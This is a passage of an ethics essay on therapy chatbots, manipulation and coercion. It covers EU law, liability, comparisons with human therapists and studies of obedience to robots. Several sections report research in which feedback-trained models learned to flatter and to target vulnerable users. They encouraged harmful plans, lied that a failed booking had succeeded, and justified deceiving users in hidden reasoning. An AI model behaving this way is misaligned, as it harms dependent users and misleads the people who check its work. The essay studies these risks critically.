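Their account of intent bears most directly on the instrument view. They count a system as intending a behaviour if people can understand the system as engaging in "a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status, and does not relieve designers of responsibility.

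Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects, which suggests a way to test for this sort of intent. A researcher could change what flattery achieves and see whether the chatbot adapts. If it stops flattering users once flattery no longer keeps them online, and switches to something that does, it is hard to call the flattery incidental. A tumour would fail this test because it grows in the same way whatever the patient agrees to. That is one reason to resist comparing a threatening chatbot with the cancer in Bloche's example, which frightened a patient into surgery without coercing her. If a chatbot threatens Nora only when she refuses, and stops once she gives in, its behaviour depends on hers much as a blackmailer's depends on the victim's.

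A defender of the instrument view can reply that this is not real intention. A thermostat adapts to the temperature, and nobody thinks it wants the room to be warm. The reply has some merit, but it makes the dispute largely about words. Nora needs protection from a system that reliably finds whatever will move her, and it matters little to her whether a philosopher would call that intending.

### How training for approval can teach flattery

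The claim that a chatbot could learn to manipulate people when nobody wanted it to may sound mysterious, but the process is simple:

1. A developer starts with a model that already gives helpful and mostly safe replies. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it answers the same message a little differently each time.
2. Users mark replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. The developer trains the model on these ratings, which makes it more likely to produce replies like the popular ones and less likely to produce replies like the unpopular ones.
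4. Some users like being told that their plans are good, even when the plans are bad. When a reply happens to lean that way, they approve of it.
5. The developer collects ratings on the new model and trains it again. It now leans slightly further towards flattery, so some of its random variations are more flattering still, and these win the most approval.
6. If users who reward flattery write differently from users who don't, the model can learn to flatter only the first group.

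At no stage does anyone decide that the chatbot should flatter people. The developer decides only that it should please them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this would happen. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In one of the four settings, the chatbot acted as a therapist to users who badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone. The researchers made these users prefer replies that supported their wishes. Within a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage them, and it became more extreme as training continued.

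Not every patient would realistically reward such replies, so the researchers then made only some users exploitable. They gave these users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the researchers left out the descriptions of these users as gullible.

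Ordinary testing can miss this problem. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A clinician who tested it while sounding sensible and independent would probably have found nothing wrong.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the model's test scores but had little effect on its therapy replies, even when these examples made up to three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but not always. In a travel-booking setting, training on approval had taught the model to lie that a booking had gone through when the system had failed. Filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New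 York in such weather.

The researchers also gave one version of the model a private space to write out its reasoning before it replied. There, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This suggests a paternalistic intention, but it doesn't settle whether the model had one because, as Williams and colleagues point out, such written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the reply.

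The experiment shows that training a model on approval ratings can lead it to target vulnerable people, but not how often this happens to real users. The users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance what some of them would reward. The models were small by today's standards, though the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the therapy setting, each conversation lasted one reply and the users already wanted to do something harmful, so the model reinforced their wishes rather than changing them. In another setting, closer to Nora's case, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.

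Some writers have overlooked these limits. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, lists a chatbot advising a recovering addict to take a "small hit of meth" among notable examples from the popular press. The addict was one of Williams and colleagues' simulated users, and they had trained the model that gave the advice.

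There is also some evidence from outside the simulation. At about the same time, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval could lead a model to mislead the real people rating its answers, though the stakes were lower. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively, which no one had intended. The company said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

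According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a later study by Shen and colleagues found that AI agents with hidden incentives could measurably shift users' beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. The shifts were short-term, and the agents had hidden incentives from the start, so the study cannot show how often training produces such agents.

### How the law treats intention

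Lawmakers have to regulate manipulation before philosophers agree about intention. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, prohibits selling, providing or using an AI system that deploys subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The last condition is that the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that all the conditions must be met.

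The words "or the effect" mean that the company need not have wanted to distort Nora's decision. Under Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs that accompany the Act, the company also need not have intended any harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative practice. The Act differs from the instrument view in both respects.

"Purposefully" is more awkward, because the Act does not specify whose purpose counts. A company could argue that flattery which emerged from training was nobody's purpose. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses a draft of the Act, avoids this result by using the same definition of intent as Carroll and colleagues. A system would then act purposefully if it systematically manipulated people to bring about some outcome, even if it did not reason as a person does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) takes the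 prohibition's underlying goal to be preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. That goal favours the broader reading, since flattery impairs Nora's decision equally whether or not anyone planned it.

The European Commission adopted guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices*. Courts may have to decide what "purposefully" means. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, the changes include two new prohibitions, later dates for the rules on high-risk systems, and new enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office.

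Under Recital 29, the prohibition should also not affect lawful medical practices, such as the psychological treatment of a mental disease, if they follow the applicable law and medical standards. This exception is sensible because therapists sometimes influence patients in ways that would look odd elsewhere, such as getting someone with a phobia of spiders to stay in a room with one. A clinic that used a chatbot for such treatment, with the patient's consent, could probably rely on the exception. The maker of a wellness app would find this harder, because it avoids medical regulation by denying that it provides treatment. Regulators would have to watch for companies that describe their apps as therapeutic only when accused of manipulation.

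The requirement of significant harm may exclude more cases than the word "purposefully" does. Krook worries about slow harm from therapeutic chatbots and doubts that the Act will prevent it, even though the Act covers harm that builds up over time. A lawyer could point to a single reckless message if it led Nora to stop her tablets and she became ill, but if she stopped after four months of mild encouragement, there might be no single reply that anyone would call manipulative.

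Other areas of law also differ on whether intention is required. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom does not require intention. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices do not require it, though courts treat proof of intention as important evidence.

Developers have also written their own rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution (January 2026) under which Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency, exploiting their emotions or threatening them. OpenAI's revised Model Spec (October 2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes honesty and human agency among its five main values. Such rules are evidence of a company's intentions, so they would help it answer a charge of deliberate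 manipulation. They also show that the company knew about the danger, which makes a failure to test for manipulation harder to excuse.

### Who is to blame

The instrument view conflates whether the chatbot manipulated Nora with who is to blame for what happened to her. Its defenders reasonably want to keep companies from blaming their software. But a company can be at fault whether or not it was the manipulator. Pepp and her co-authors say that the algorithm itself manipulates people, and they still conclude that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing such an algorithm.

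Whether a patient was manipulated is a separate question from whether the company is to blame. If a chatbot gives Nora the wrong instructions for tapering her dose because nobody checked them, the company is to blame even though nobody manipulated her. If a careful developer tests for flattery, finds none, and later discovers that the chatbot flatters one unusual group of patients, the chatbot may have manipulated them even though the developer was not at fault. The developer would be to blame if it learned of the problem in March and did nothing until June.

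Blame can also fall on several people. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found many authors who would hold designers accountable, and others who would include everyone involved in development. A clinician who recommended a chatbot to a patient it didn't suit might share the blame. Some authors question whether it is fair to blame anyone for a decision that even experts cannot explain. But doctors do not fully understand how some common medicines work, and regulators still expect the manufacturers to test them for side effects. Similarly, a company needs to know how its chatbot tends to affect people, and it can often find this out without knowing why the chatbot has those effects.

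Courts can sometimes avoid the question of intention. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide in February 2024. Her claims included negligence, which does not require proof that the company meant any harm, and strict product liability, which does not require proof that it was even careless. She also accused the company of intentionally inflicting emotional distress, a claim for which its state of mind would matter.

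How much blame a company deserves for unintended manipulation depends largely on what it could have foreseen. In 2022, a developer who trained a chatbot on users' ratings might not have foreseen that it would encourage a lonely patient to stop her medication. The experiment by Williams and colleagues and the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update have since made this risk known, so a developer who now does the same without checking how the chatbot treats its most dependent users could not plausibly claim to be surprised.

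## The view that chatbots do nothing that human therapists do not do

A developer accused of manipulation might answer that therapists have always worked on their patients' feelings, and that few people call psychotherapy manipulation. If chatbots do only what therapists do, perhaps they deserve no special suspicion.

This argument from parity could equally lead to the opposite conclusion. If a chatbot wrongs Nora by flattering her into stopping her tablets, a therapist who flattered her in the same way would too. The comparison still helps separate the problems that arise whenever anyone tries to change a troubled person's mind from those that arise only with machines or the companies that sell them.

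### Therapy as persuasion

People usually see a therapist because they want to think, feel or behave differently, so a therapist who had no influence on them would disappoint them. Jerome Frank, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, made this influence the theme of his 1961 book *Persuasion and Healing*. According to *On Persuasion and Healing*, a later reflection on the book, the forces in psychotherapy also operate in religious healing, placebos and rhetoric. In each case the healer urges the sufferer to accept the healer's "assumptive world", the assumptions through which a person makes sense of life.

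According to *Cultural concepts in persuasion and healing*, Frank noted that cult induction and even coercive interrogation could change people's assumptions as effectively as psychotherapy. A healer's power comes partly from the status his culture gives him and from his command of its symbols, such as stethoscopes and charts or a shaman's sand paintings. A chatbot gains some power in the same way when its maker calls it a therapist.

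Frank's account helps explain why patients change, but it does not show whether they were treated properly. A woman who stops reading every unanswered message as a rejection has changed her assumptions, and so has a recruit who comes to believe that his family is evil. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask whether the new assumptions are true and whether the person had a fair chance to examine them, and the same questions apply to a chatbot.

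### Does motivational interviewing manipulate?

Therapists disagree about whether motivational interviewing, which counsellors have long used with problem drinkers, is manipulative. The counsellor gets the client to voice her own reasons for changing. Black and Forsberg (2020) explain in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* that the counsellor draws out and reinforces "change talk" and tries not to prompt "sustain talk", which favours carrying on as before.

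Suppose a counsellor wants Nora to restart her tablets. The counsellor asks her to say more when she mentions the winter she could hardly get out of bed, but nods and moves on when she mentions her side effects. Nora gives all the reasons herself and the counsellor says nothing false, but Nora hears herself make a more one-sided case than she would have made alone.

William Miller, who founded motivational interviewing with Stephen Rollnick, addressed the charge of manipulation in *Motivational Interviewing* (1994). He distinguished three things that critics might mean by the charge: that the method changes behaviour effectively, that it changes people who have not asked to change, and that it may work through processes that are not immediately apparent. Only the last resembles the view that manipulation is hidden influence. In *Ten things that motivational interviewing is not* (2009), Miller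 and Rollnick denied that the method is a way of tricking people. They have also argued that it cannot work unless the change fits the client's own goals or values.

Black and Forsberg doubt this, arguing that reinforcing almost anything a client says might influence her, whether or not it reflects what she really values. In *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, Black and Helgason (2018) consider the reply that even skilled counsellors often fail, which suggests that the method depends on motivation clients already have. But they point out that even if some people were not manipulated, others may have been. A success rate, like a compliance rate, does not show whether anyone was manipulated.

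Black and Forsberg would accept some risk of manipulation when motivational interviewing has large benefits, such as when counsellors use it to encourage people with HIV to keep taking their medication. Miller and Rollnick rule out using the method to sell a product or to fill private treatment beds. *From Persuasion to Partnership* (2026), a review of the method's use by vets, says the central question is how consciously practitioners influence people and for what purpose.

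The dispute partly supports the view that chatbots do only what human therapists do, since respectable therapists use selective emphasis and cannot be sure that it never manipulates anyone. But the counsellor has chosen a direction for Nora's sake and could defend that choice. A chatbot that has learned to please its users reinforces whatever they seem to favour, so it might encourage Nora to stop her tablets in March and restart them in April.

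### The ladder of treatment pressures

Mental health staff also put pressure on patients more openly. In 2008, George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum arranged these pressures in a hierarchy. Hempeler and colleagues call it the most influential model of its kind in *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* (2023). The first four examples below come from a case in Valenti and Giacco's *Persuasion or coercion?* (2022). A forty-year-old man with schizophrenia lives alone, hears distressing voices, and refuses the medication that has helped him before.

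1. Persuasion: the clinician explains why the medication matters and what may happen without it.
2. Interpersonal leverage: the clinician, who has repeatedly saved the man from eviction, says that it is frustrating to go on caring for him unless he engages more with treatment.
3. Inducement: the clinician promises to support his application for money to buy a television if he engages more.
4. Threat: the clinician says that the team will help him avoid another eviction only if he takes his medication or regularly attends a drop-in centre.
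5. Compulsion: doctors admit him to hospital against his will, where the law allows it.

A clinician needs a stronger justification for each higher rung. Szmukler and Appelbaum use Wertheimer's moral baseline to separate inducements from threats. Offering the man help with the television is an inducement if the team does not owe him that help, while withholding help with his landlord is a threat if the team does owe it. On their account, only certain threats count as informal coercion, which works through what staff say. Formal coercion, such as involuntary admission or physical restraint, overrides the patient's will.

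A chatbot can easily use the milder forms of pressure. "I will be lonely if you go" is interpersonal leverage, and clinicians say similar things. *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry* (Pelto-Piri et al., 2019) quotes a clinician who had told suicidal patients, "I'd be really sad if you took your own life." Both statements put pressure on the same feelings, but the clinician may well have been telling the truth.

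### How 227 professionals drew the lines

Valenti and Giacco reanalysed the transcripts of 36 focus groups to find out which of these pressures mental health professionals would themselves call informal coercion. Researchers had held the groups in 2014 with 227 professionals, most of them psychiatrists or nurses, with four groups in each of nine countries: Canada, Chile, Croatia, Italy, Mexico, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A facilitator explained the first four rungs of the ladder, and each group then spent one to two hours discussing the man with schizophrenia and a woman with bipolar disorder.

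The professionals disagreed about every level of pressure. A Norwegian nurse denied that persuasion was coercion, because staff can give patients good information and respond to their concerns. But a Croatian psychiatrist described stressing a drug's antidepressant effect, and not mentioning its antipsychotic effect, to a patient who did not recognise his psychotic symptoms. On interpersonal leverage, a Mexican psychiatrist approved of handling patients' emotions for their own well-being, while an Italian psychiatrist called it coercion to use a patient's trust to change his mind.

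A Spanish psychologist regarded inducements as negotiation. A Swedish nurse described staff who looked after patients' cigarettes and offered to fetch one if the patient took his medicine. This looks less like a gift because the cigarettes already belonged to the patient. A Croatian psychiatrist was unsure whether to call such offers threats, rewards or extortion, but thought them good "either way".

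Some staff defended even threats as simply giving patients the facts. An Italian psychiatrist thought it better for a mother to know in advance that if she became unwell, she might not see her daughter. But human staff, like chatbots, evidently bluff too, because a Canadian nurse objected to warning patients that they will lose their homes. The nurse's reasons were that staff keep fighting for patients' housing whatever the patients do, and that empty threats destroy trust.

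Valenti and Giacco conclude that influence becomes coercive when it uses a lever, such as trust or selected information, turns treatment into a conditional offer, and takes away the patient's free choice. They associate coercion with the condition "I will help you if and only if you take your medication." They distinguish this from "If you take your medication, I will help you," which leaves open whether help might come anyway. But ordinary sales also take the "if and only if" form, so what the clinician owes the patient seems to matter more than the logical form of the offer. Their conclusion also risks treating selective information as coercion, when it would count as manipulation under the standard accounts.

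The disagreement makes the parity argument harder to apply, because there is no single standard of "what therapists do" for a chatbot to meet. The groups also included no patients, who might have drawn the lines elsewhere. Hempeler and colleagues cite two studies in which nurses said they had used only persuasion in more than half of the cases that patients reported as informal coercion.

### Threats that clinicians can carry out

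Chatbots may be less coercive than human therapists. Psychiatrists can have some patients admitted to hospital against their will. In some countries they can also use community treatment orders, which, as *Coercion in community mental health care* (2016) explains, can require a patient to continue treatment while living at home. Staff may also control access to things such as assisted housing, by writing the report that determines whether someone gets a place.

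These powers can affect a conversation even when nobody mentions them. Hempeler and colleagues imagine Alex, who has been involuntarily admitted several times and now wants to go home. His psychiatrist has no legal grounds for keeping him, so she tells him she really thinks he should stay. In one version, a friendly nurse has waited with him in an ordinary doctor's room, and he decides the psychiatrist has a point. In another, a security guard is sitting outside and the room contains a bench like the one staff once strapped him to, and Alex agrees to stay because he is afraid.

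The psychiatrist uses the same words each time, but Hempeler and colleagues think she coerces Alex in the room with the bench, even if she doesn't mean to. On their account, a clinician's proposal is coercive if the circumstances justify the patient's belief that the clinician will respond to a refusal by making him worse off than he ought to be, and he understandably sees no reasonable alternative. They quote a real patient who said, "If I stopped my medication, I'd be sectioned in 24 hours, I guarantee." In a study of 100 people recently admitted to a hospital in South London, two-thirds of the voluntary patients were unsure whether they were free to leave.

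A general-purpose chatbot is not connected to a hospital, so if Nora feared that it would have her locked up for stopping her tablets, her belief would probably be unjustified, and on this account the chatbot would not have coerced her. A chatbot in her hospital's app is different, because she could reasonably wonder which staff read her messages and what they might do about them. A chatbot run by a company that can alert her relatives or the emergency services falls somewhere in between.

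Many human therapists have little legal power either. A private counsellor usually cannot detain anyone, although she may have to break confidentiality if a patient is in danger. Staff who have such powers may avoid using them. The home-care workers whom Hertzberg and colleagues followed knew little about their legal right to make a formal decision to use coercion. In most countries the law limits formal coercion, but informal pressure typically has no such rules, even though *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment* (Hotzy and Jaeger, 2016) describes it as ubiquitous in mental health services and often unintentional.

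### What a therapist owes a patient

One can argue against parity even if chatbots use no new techniques. A friend and a financial adviser might recommend the same pension in the same words, but only the adviser has a professional duty to check that it suits the buyer. *A Critical Discussion of Strategies and Ramifications of Implementing Conversational Agents* (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that replacing a therapist with a chatbot also removes the therapist's duties.

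A therapist has a duty of care, which includes respecting the patient's decisions and explaining the possible effects of treatment. She must also keep assessing whether the patient is a danger to himself or others, and sometimes warn someone. A patient she harms can complain to her licensing body or, in the United States, sue for malpractice. Herbener and colleagues find it unclear how anyone could bring a malpractice claim against a program, and they doubt that chatbots will be able to fulfil the duty to warn in the foreseeable future. The alerts that OpenAI introduced in 2025 partly serve this purpose, but the company decides when to send them, whereas a therapist's profession sets standards for her judgement.

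Supervision is particularly useful for detecting influence that nobody intends. A therapist who describes a difficult case to a supervisor may learn that she has been steering the patient towards the decision she would have made herself. A chatbot's maker could review far more conversations than any supervisor, if it chose to and users' privacy allowed it.

The safeguards for human therapy have gaps too. In the United States, psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers and pastoral counsellors can all provide psychotherapy, though their training differs. The European Union does not regulate psychotherapy as such, and malpractice suits are much less common in most of its member states than in the United States. Human therapists also have commercial motives. Frank himself called psychotherapy a "major, lucrative American industry" crowded with entrepreneurs, and a therapist who charges by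 the hour has a reason to keep her patients coming.

But a therapist can see only so many patients, and if she has a waiting list, she can easily replace one who recovers. A subscription app has no such limit, so its owner gains from keeping every user. The app is also available at two in the morning, when the people who might disagree with it are asleep. A therapist's patients spend the six days between sessions at work and with friends and family, who may counter her influence.

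A single chatbot also speaks to a very large number of patients. Suppose a therapist has forty patients on antidepressants, and something in her manner leads one in twenty to stop taking them when they shouldn't. She has harmed two people. A chatbot with the same fault that advised a million such patients would harm 50,000. Nora could take her therapist's advice to a second therapist, who might spot the mistake, but asking the same chatbot again in a new window would not really give her a second opinion. On the other hand, the company has the chatbot's transcripts and can correct the fault for everyone at once, while nobody may ever notice the therapist's fault because her sessions are private.

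Herbener and colleagues recommend against replacing therapists with chatbots until regulation improves, unless no other option is available. That exception covers many people who now use chatbots. Nora's doctor could not see her for six weeks, and no conscientious therapist was immediately available on the evening she asked for advice.

### More advice and fewer questions

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) had seventeen licensed therapists and seven popular chatbots answer the same scripted messages from two fictional people. One was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents, and the other described depression and social anxiety before mentioning suicidal thoughts.

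Two raters coded every reply. On average, the chatbots made suggestions 7.4 times and the therapists 3.0 times. The chatbots asked for more detail 3.4 times, compared with 6.6 for the therapists, and reassured and affirmed the person more often. The chatbots also wrote more, about 1,415 words on average compared with 393, which gave them more room for suggestions but cannot explain why they asked about half as many questions.

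The therapists then read the replies of three of the chatbots without knowing which was which. They praised the empathy but found much of the advice generic, and one compared a chatbot's directive manner to a trainee's. When the fictional patient became suicidal, however, they thought the chatbots were not directive enough. A therapist in that situation would ask about the patient's plans and insist on getting help, and can do this while still respecting the patient's autonomy. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific number to call, and two of those did so late.

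The study is weak evidence about influence because it had no patients, so nobody could measure whether anyone would have followed the advice. A clear suggestion is also easy to recognise and reject, while a well-chosen question may lead someone to a conclusion that feels like their own. One of the therapists said that a reason to ask questions is that people are more likely to believe conclusions they reach themselves. If so, the therapists' questions might have influenced a real patient more than the chatbots' suggestions.

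The therapists were also responding to scripts in writing, which is not how most of them work. The researchers used the chatbots as they were in May 2024, and none was designed for therapy. Developers have since replaced those models several times, and a company can instruct a newer one to ask more questions. The gap between 7.4 and 3.0 therefore reflects how some general-purpose and companion chatbots behaved then, not a fixed difference between machines and people.

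### Transference

Patients sometimes redirect feelings about someone else, often a parent, onto their therapist. Psychoanalysts call this transference. Suppose Nora's father used to scold her for every mistake. She might hide from her therapist that she has stopped taking her tablets, or restart them only to avoid disapproval. The therapist may have done nothing to cause this, but could exploit it by telling Nora how disappointed she would be if Nora stopped taking them.

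She could also help Nora notice it. Many therapists learn to recognise transference and countertransference, the therapist's own emotional reaction to the patient. If Nora admits that she has stopped and her therapist responds with interest instead of anger, Nora may discover that not everyone will treat her as her father did. Herbener and colleagues call such moments, when someone expects rejection and receives warmth, corrective emotional experiences, and suggest that chatbots may not be able to provide them.

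Nora might find it easier to tell a chatbot about her tablets. Herbener and colleagues cite several studies in which people were more willing to disclose sensitive matters to a computer than to a person, perhaps because they did not expect it to judge them. But if Nora never feared the chatbot's judgement, a kind response from it would give her little reason to fear other people's judgement less.

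Transference does not require the other party to have feelings, so it could presumably happen with a program. Nora might come to see a chatbot that remembers her, always answers and rarely disagrees as the parent she wishes she'd had. The therapists in the study by Scholich and colleagues expected some long-term users to become attached and overly dependent, especially people whose earlier relationships had hurt them. Scholich and colleagues also cite a finding by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that users of AI companion apps averaged 180 sessions a month, about six a day. Frequent use may be a sign of dependence, but it doesn't show that users are redirecting feelings from earlier relationships onto the app.

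A therapist's fees, holidays and fifty-minute sessions keep reminding a patient that she is not a parent or a friend. Professional codes also forbid her to start a sexual relationship with him, partly because his attachment may make it hard for him to refuse. A chatbot cannot fall in love with a patient or take offence at him, which removes some of the dangers of countertransference. But a chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to encourage an attachment, and it has no supervisor to question what it does.

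### Therapists and chatbots point by point

A chatbot that a clinic provides differs from one that a patient finds on her own, so the table treats them separately.

| | Human clinician | General-purpose chatbot | Chatbot provided by a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to threaten | Sometimes great, including involuntary admission and control over benefits | Little, unless it can use the patient's accounts or contact other people | Little of its own, but it may speak for staff with legal powers |
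| Means of hidden influence | Selective emphasis, trust and transference | Similar means, plus flattery learned in training and messages tested on other users | Similar to a general-purpose chatbot, with the clinic's authority added |
| Motive | Usually the patient's welfare, alongside fees or convenience | The company's wish for users and revenue; whether the program has aims is disputed | The clinic's aims, including saving staff time, and the supplier's |
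| Accountability | Licensing, supervision and malpractice claims, though these vary by country | Mainly product and consumer law and the company's own rules | Clinicians keep their duty of care, but may share responsibility with the supplier |

Providing the chatbot through a clinic improves accountability but may restore the therapist's power to threaten the patient. Herbener and colleagues warn that a therapist could check how often a patient used the chatbot, and that the patient might reasonably feel constantly watched. Someone with Alex's history might therefore speak more freely to a chatbot unconnected to his hospital. Nora had no such reason to fear her doctor, and she would have gained more from an adviser who was accountable for telling her to stop taking her tablets.

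## Whether people comply more with machines than with humans

The worry about compliance with therapy chatbots assumes that people are more likely to follow advice from a chatbot than the same advice from a human therapist. Fiske and colleagues treat this as an established finding, but the relevant passage in the review they cite compares robots with computers, not with people. Researchers who have compared machines with people directly have more often found that people comply less with the machine, or about equally with both.

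Whether people comply more with machines than with humans depends largely on the kind of compliance. Someone who continues a dull job because they were told to is obeying an order. Someone persuaded by an argument has changed their opinion, but may not change their behavior. Medical advice usually can't be enforced by the person giving it, and following it by doing exercises every morning takes persistence that the other two kinds of compliance don't. A machine might be good at getting one kind of compliance and bad at getting another.

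### Where the claim comes from

Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues report that people are sometimes more compliant with robots than with humans, citing a 2020 book chapter by Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx. Those three had already made the claim in their 2019 article, without the word "sometimes". Their only reference for it there was Elizabeth Broadbent's 2017 review, *Interactions With Robots*.

Broadbent's review covers how people think, feel and behave towards robots. Under the heading "Robots Versus Other Technologies", she asks whether people form different relationships with robots, on-screen characters and computers. She writes that people tend to have a closer therapeutic alliance (the working bond between patient and therapist) with a robot than with a computer, and also "to be more compliant with the instructions of robots". This second comparison is also with computers, and the two studies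 she cites for it compared machines with machines. Read alone, the quoted words could easily be taken to mean that people comply more with robots than with other people.

In the first study, Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal (2008) gave people a robot diet coach, a computer diet coach, or a paper diary. People kept using the robot longer than the computer or the diary, and they rated their alliance with the robot higher than their alliance with the computer. But how long people use something is only loosely related to whether they do what it asks, and none of the three groups had a human dietician.

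Broadbent co-wrote the second, Mann, MacDonald and colleagues (2015), *People respond better to robots than computer tablets delivering healthcare instructions*. Sixty-five members of the public interacted with either a robot or a tablet computer. Both ran the same software and spoke with the same voice. The device asked about the person's health, then asked them to do simple physical tests and a relaxation exercise. People who had the robot were more likely to follow the relaxation instructions. They also talked and smiled more, trusted the device more, and were keener to interact with it again.

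If these results apply to chatbots at all, they count against the worry. Most chatbots run on a phone or a laptop, so they are more like the tablet than the robot, and people followed the tablet less. The comparison isn't exact, because Mann and colleagues' tablet spoke aloud and followed a script, while most chatbots write and can answer whatever the user brings up. But the fact that people complied more with a robot than with a tablet doesn't show that they would comply more with a program on a tablet than with a therapist.

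Broadbent compares robots with people on other matters. She describes interviews about a robot that gave out instructions and flyers in a shopping mall, in which 65% of people said they would rather have the service from a robot than from a human. Some explained that the robot did not judge people by their appearance. This preference might make people more willing to listen, but the interviews did not test whether they did what the robot told them.

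Broadbent also discusses children with autism, one of the groups that Fiske and colleagues thought greater compliance might help. In one of the stronger clinical studies, children working on a shared task behaved much the same socially with a robot as with a human, except that they made a different amount of eye contact, possibly because of novelty. Fiske and colleagues are more optimistic and mention early studies in which people with autism performed better with robots than with human therapists. Broadbent thinks most of this research is too small and too loosely designed to support any conclusion.

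People may comply more with machines than with humans even if the source cited for that claim does not support it. Since at least 2013, several groups of researchers have tested the claim properly by having a machine and a person make the same request.

### Renaming files for Jim

Many of these tests borrow from experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the 1960s. Milgram had ordinary men give what they believed were electric shocks to someone who made mistakes in a learning task. Whenever a man hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat urged him on with increasingly insistent scripted phrases, and many of the men continued to the most dangerous level. Some later researchers kept the phrases but replaced the shocks with a boring task.

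Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, asked people to change the ending of computer files from "jpg" to "png" by hand. The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants did not know how many there would be. An experimenter, either a man or a small humanoid robot called Nao, supervised them and urged them to continue if they seemed reluctant. The session ended after 80 minutes. At that point, 86% of the people supervised by the man were still obeying, compared with 46% of those supervised by the robot.

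The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) describes participants arguing with the robot, proposing compromises and trying to persuade it with logic. Some kept renaming files even though, they said afterwards, they had thought the robot might be broken. The researchers had told everyone that they could leave at any time, and many participants pointed this out to the robot but stayed.

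Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, compared several kinds of machine in the same role. With a disc-shaped robot, 38% of people kept working to the end, and with a computer server that had lights and sounds, 50% did. The figures for the human and for Nao exactly match those from 2013, so they probably come from the same sessions, and the two publications should not count as independent confirmation.

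The result for the server is the most relevant to chatbots, since a server has no face or limbs. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no sign that a robot's body affected obedience, and suggest that its perceived authority may matter more, but with groups of this size they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, a machine evidently does not need to look human to keep about half of people at a job they want to leave, although a person keeps more of them there.

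Researchers at SWPS University in Poland later found a smaller gap, with 63% of people obeying a humanoid robot on a tedious task and 75% obeying a human. Those who worked for the robot were also slower and less effective. People who count as compliant can therefore differ in how much effort they make.

### Nine extra minutes and twenty

The most detailed comparison comes from research for the US Air Force. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring et al., 2021) tested how long people would keep practising a difficult task, finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, because a coach told them to. Participants believed they were practising for a test they could take whenever they felt ready, but there was no test, and the encouraging scores they saw were invented.

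The first four times a participant tried to move on, the coach urged more practice. The coach began with "Please continue with practice" and ended by calling further practice "absolutely essential". Participants could ignore the coach and try again to move on. The researchers measured the time from the first attempt to the fifth, when the session ended.

In the first study, 60 civilians each had a coach that was either a woman, a Nao robot, or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner). After first asking to stop, people kept practising for an average of 21.5 minutes with the human coach, but only 9.6 minutes with Nao and 9.8 with the Roomba. The second study used 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, whose training emphasises following orders, and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The cadets continued for 27.6 minutes with the human coach but only 7.8 to 11.4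 minutes with the robots, and they stopped soonest with Baxter despite its size.

People with robot coaches stopped sooner, but not because they were less interested in the task. Participants with either kind of coach practised for about nine minutes before first trying to stop, and afterwards they identified the vehicles about as accurately for a robot as for a human.

The human coach also had few of the advantages that people normally have. She followed the same script as the robots, moved as little as they did, and did not respond to questions outside the script. A coach free of these restrictions could have answered those questions, noticed that someone was getting bored, or made a joke. A scripted chatbot is as limited as these robots, but one built on a large language model can reply to almost anything. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much people would comply with such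 a chatbot, as well as with a human coach.

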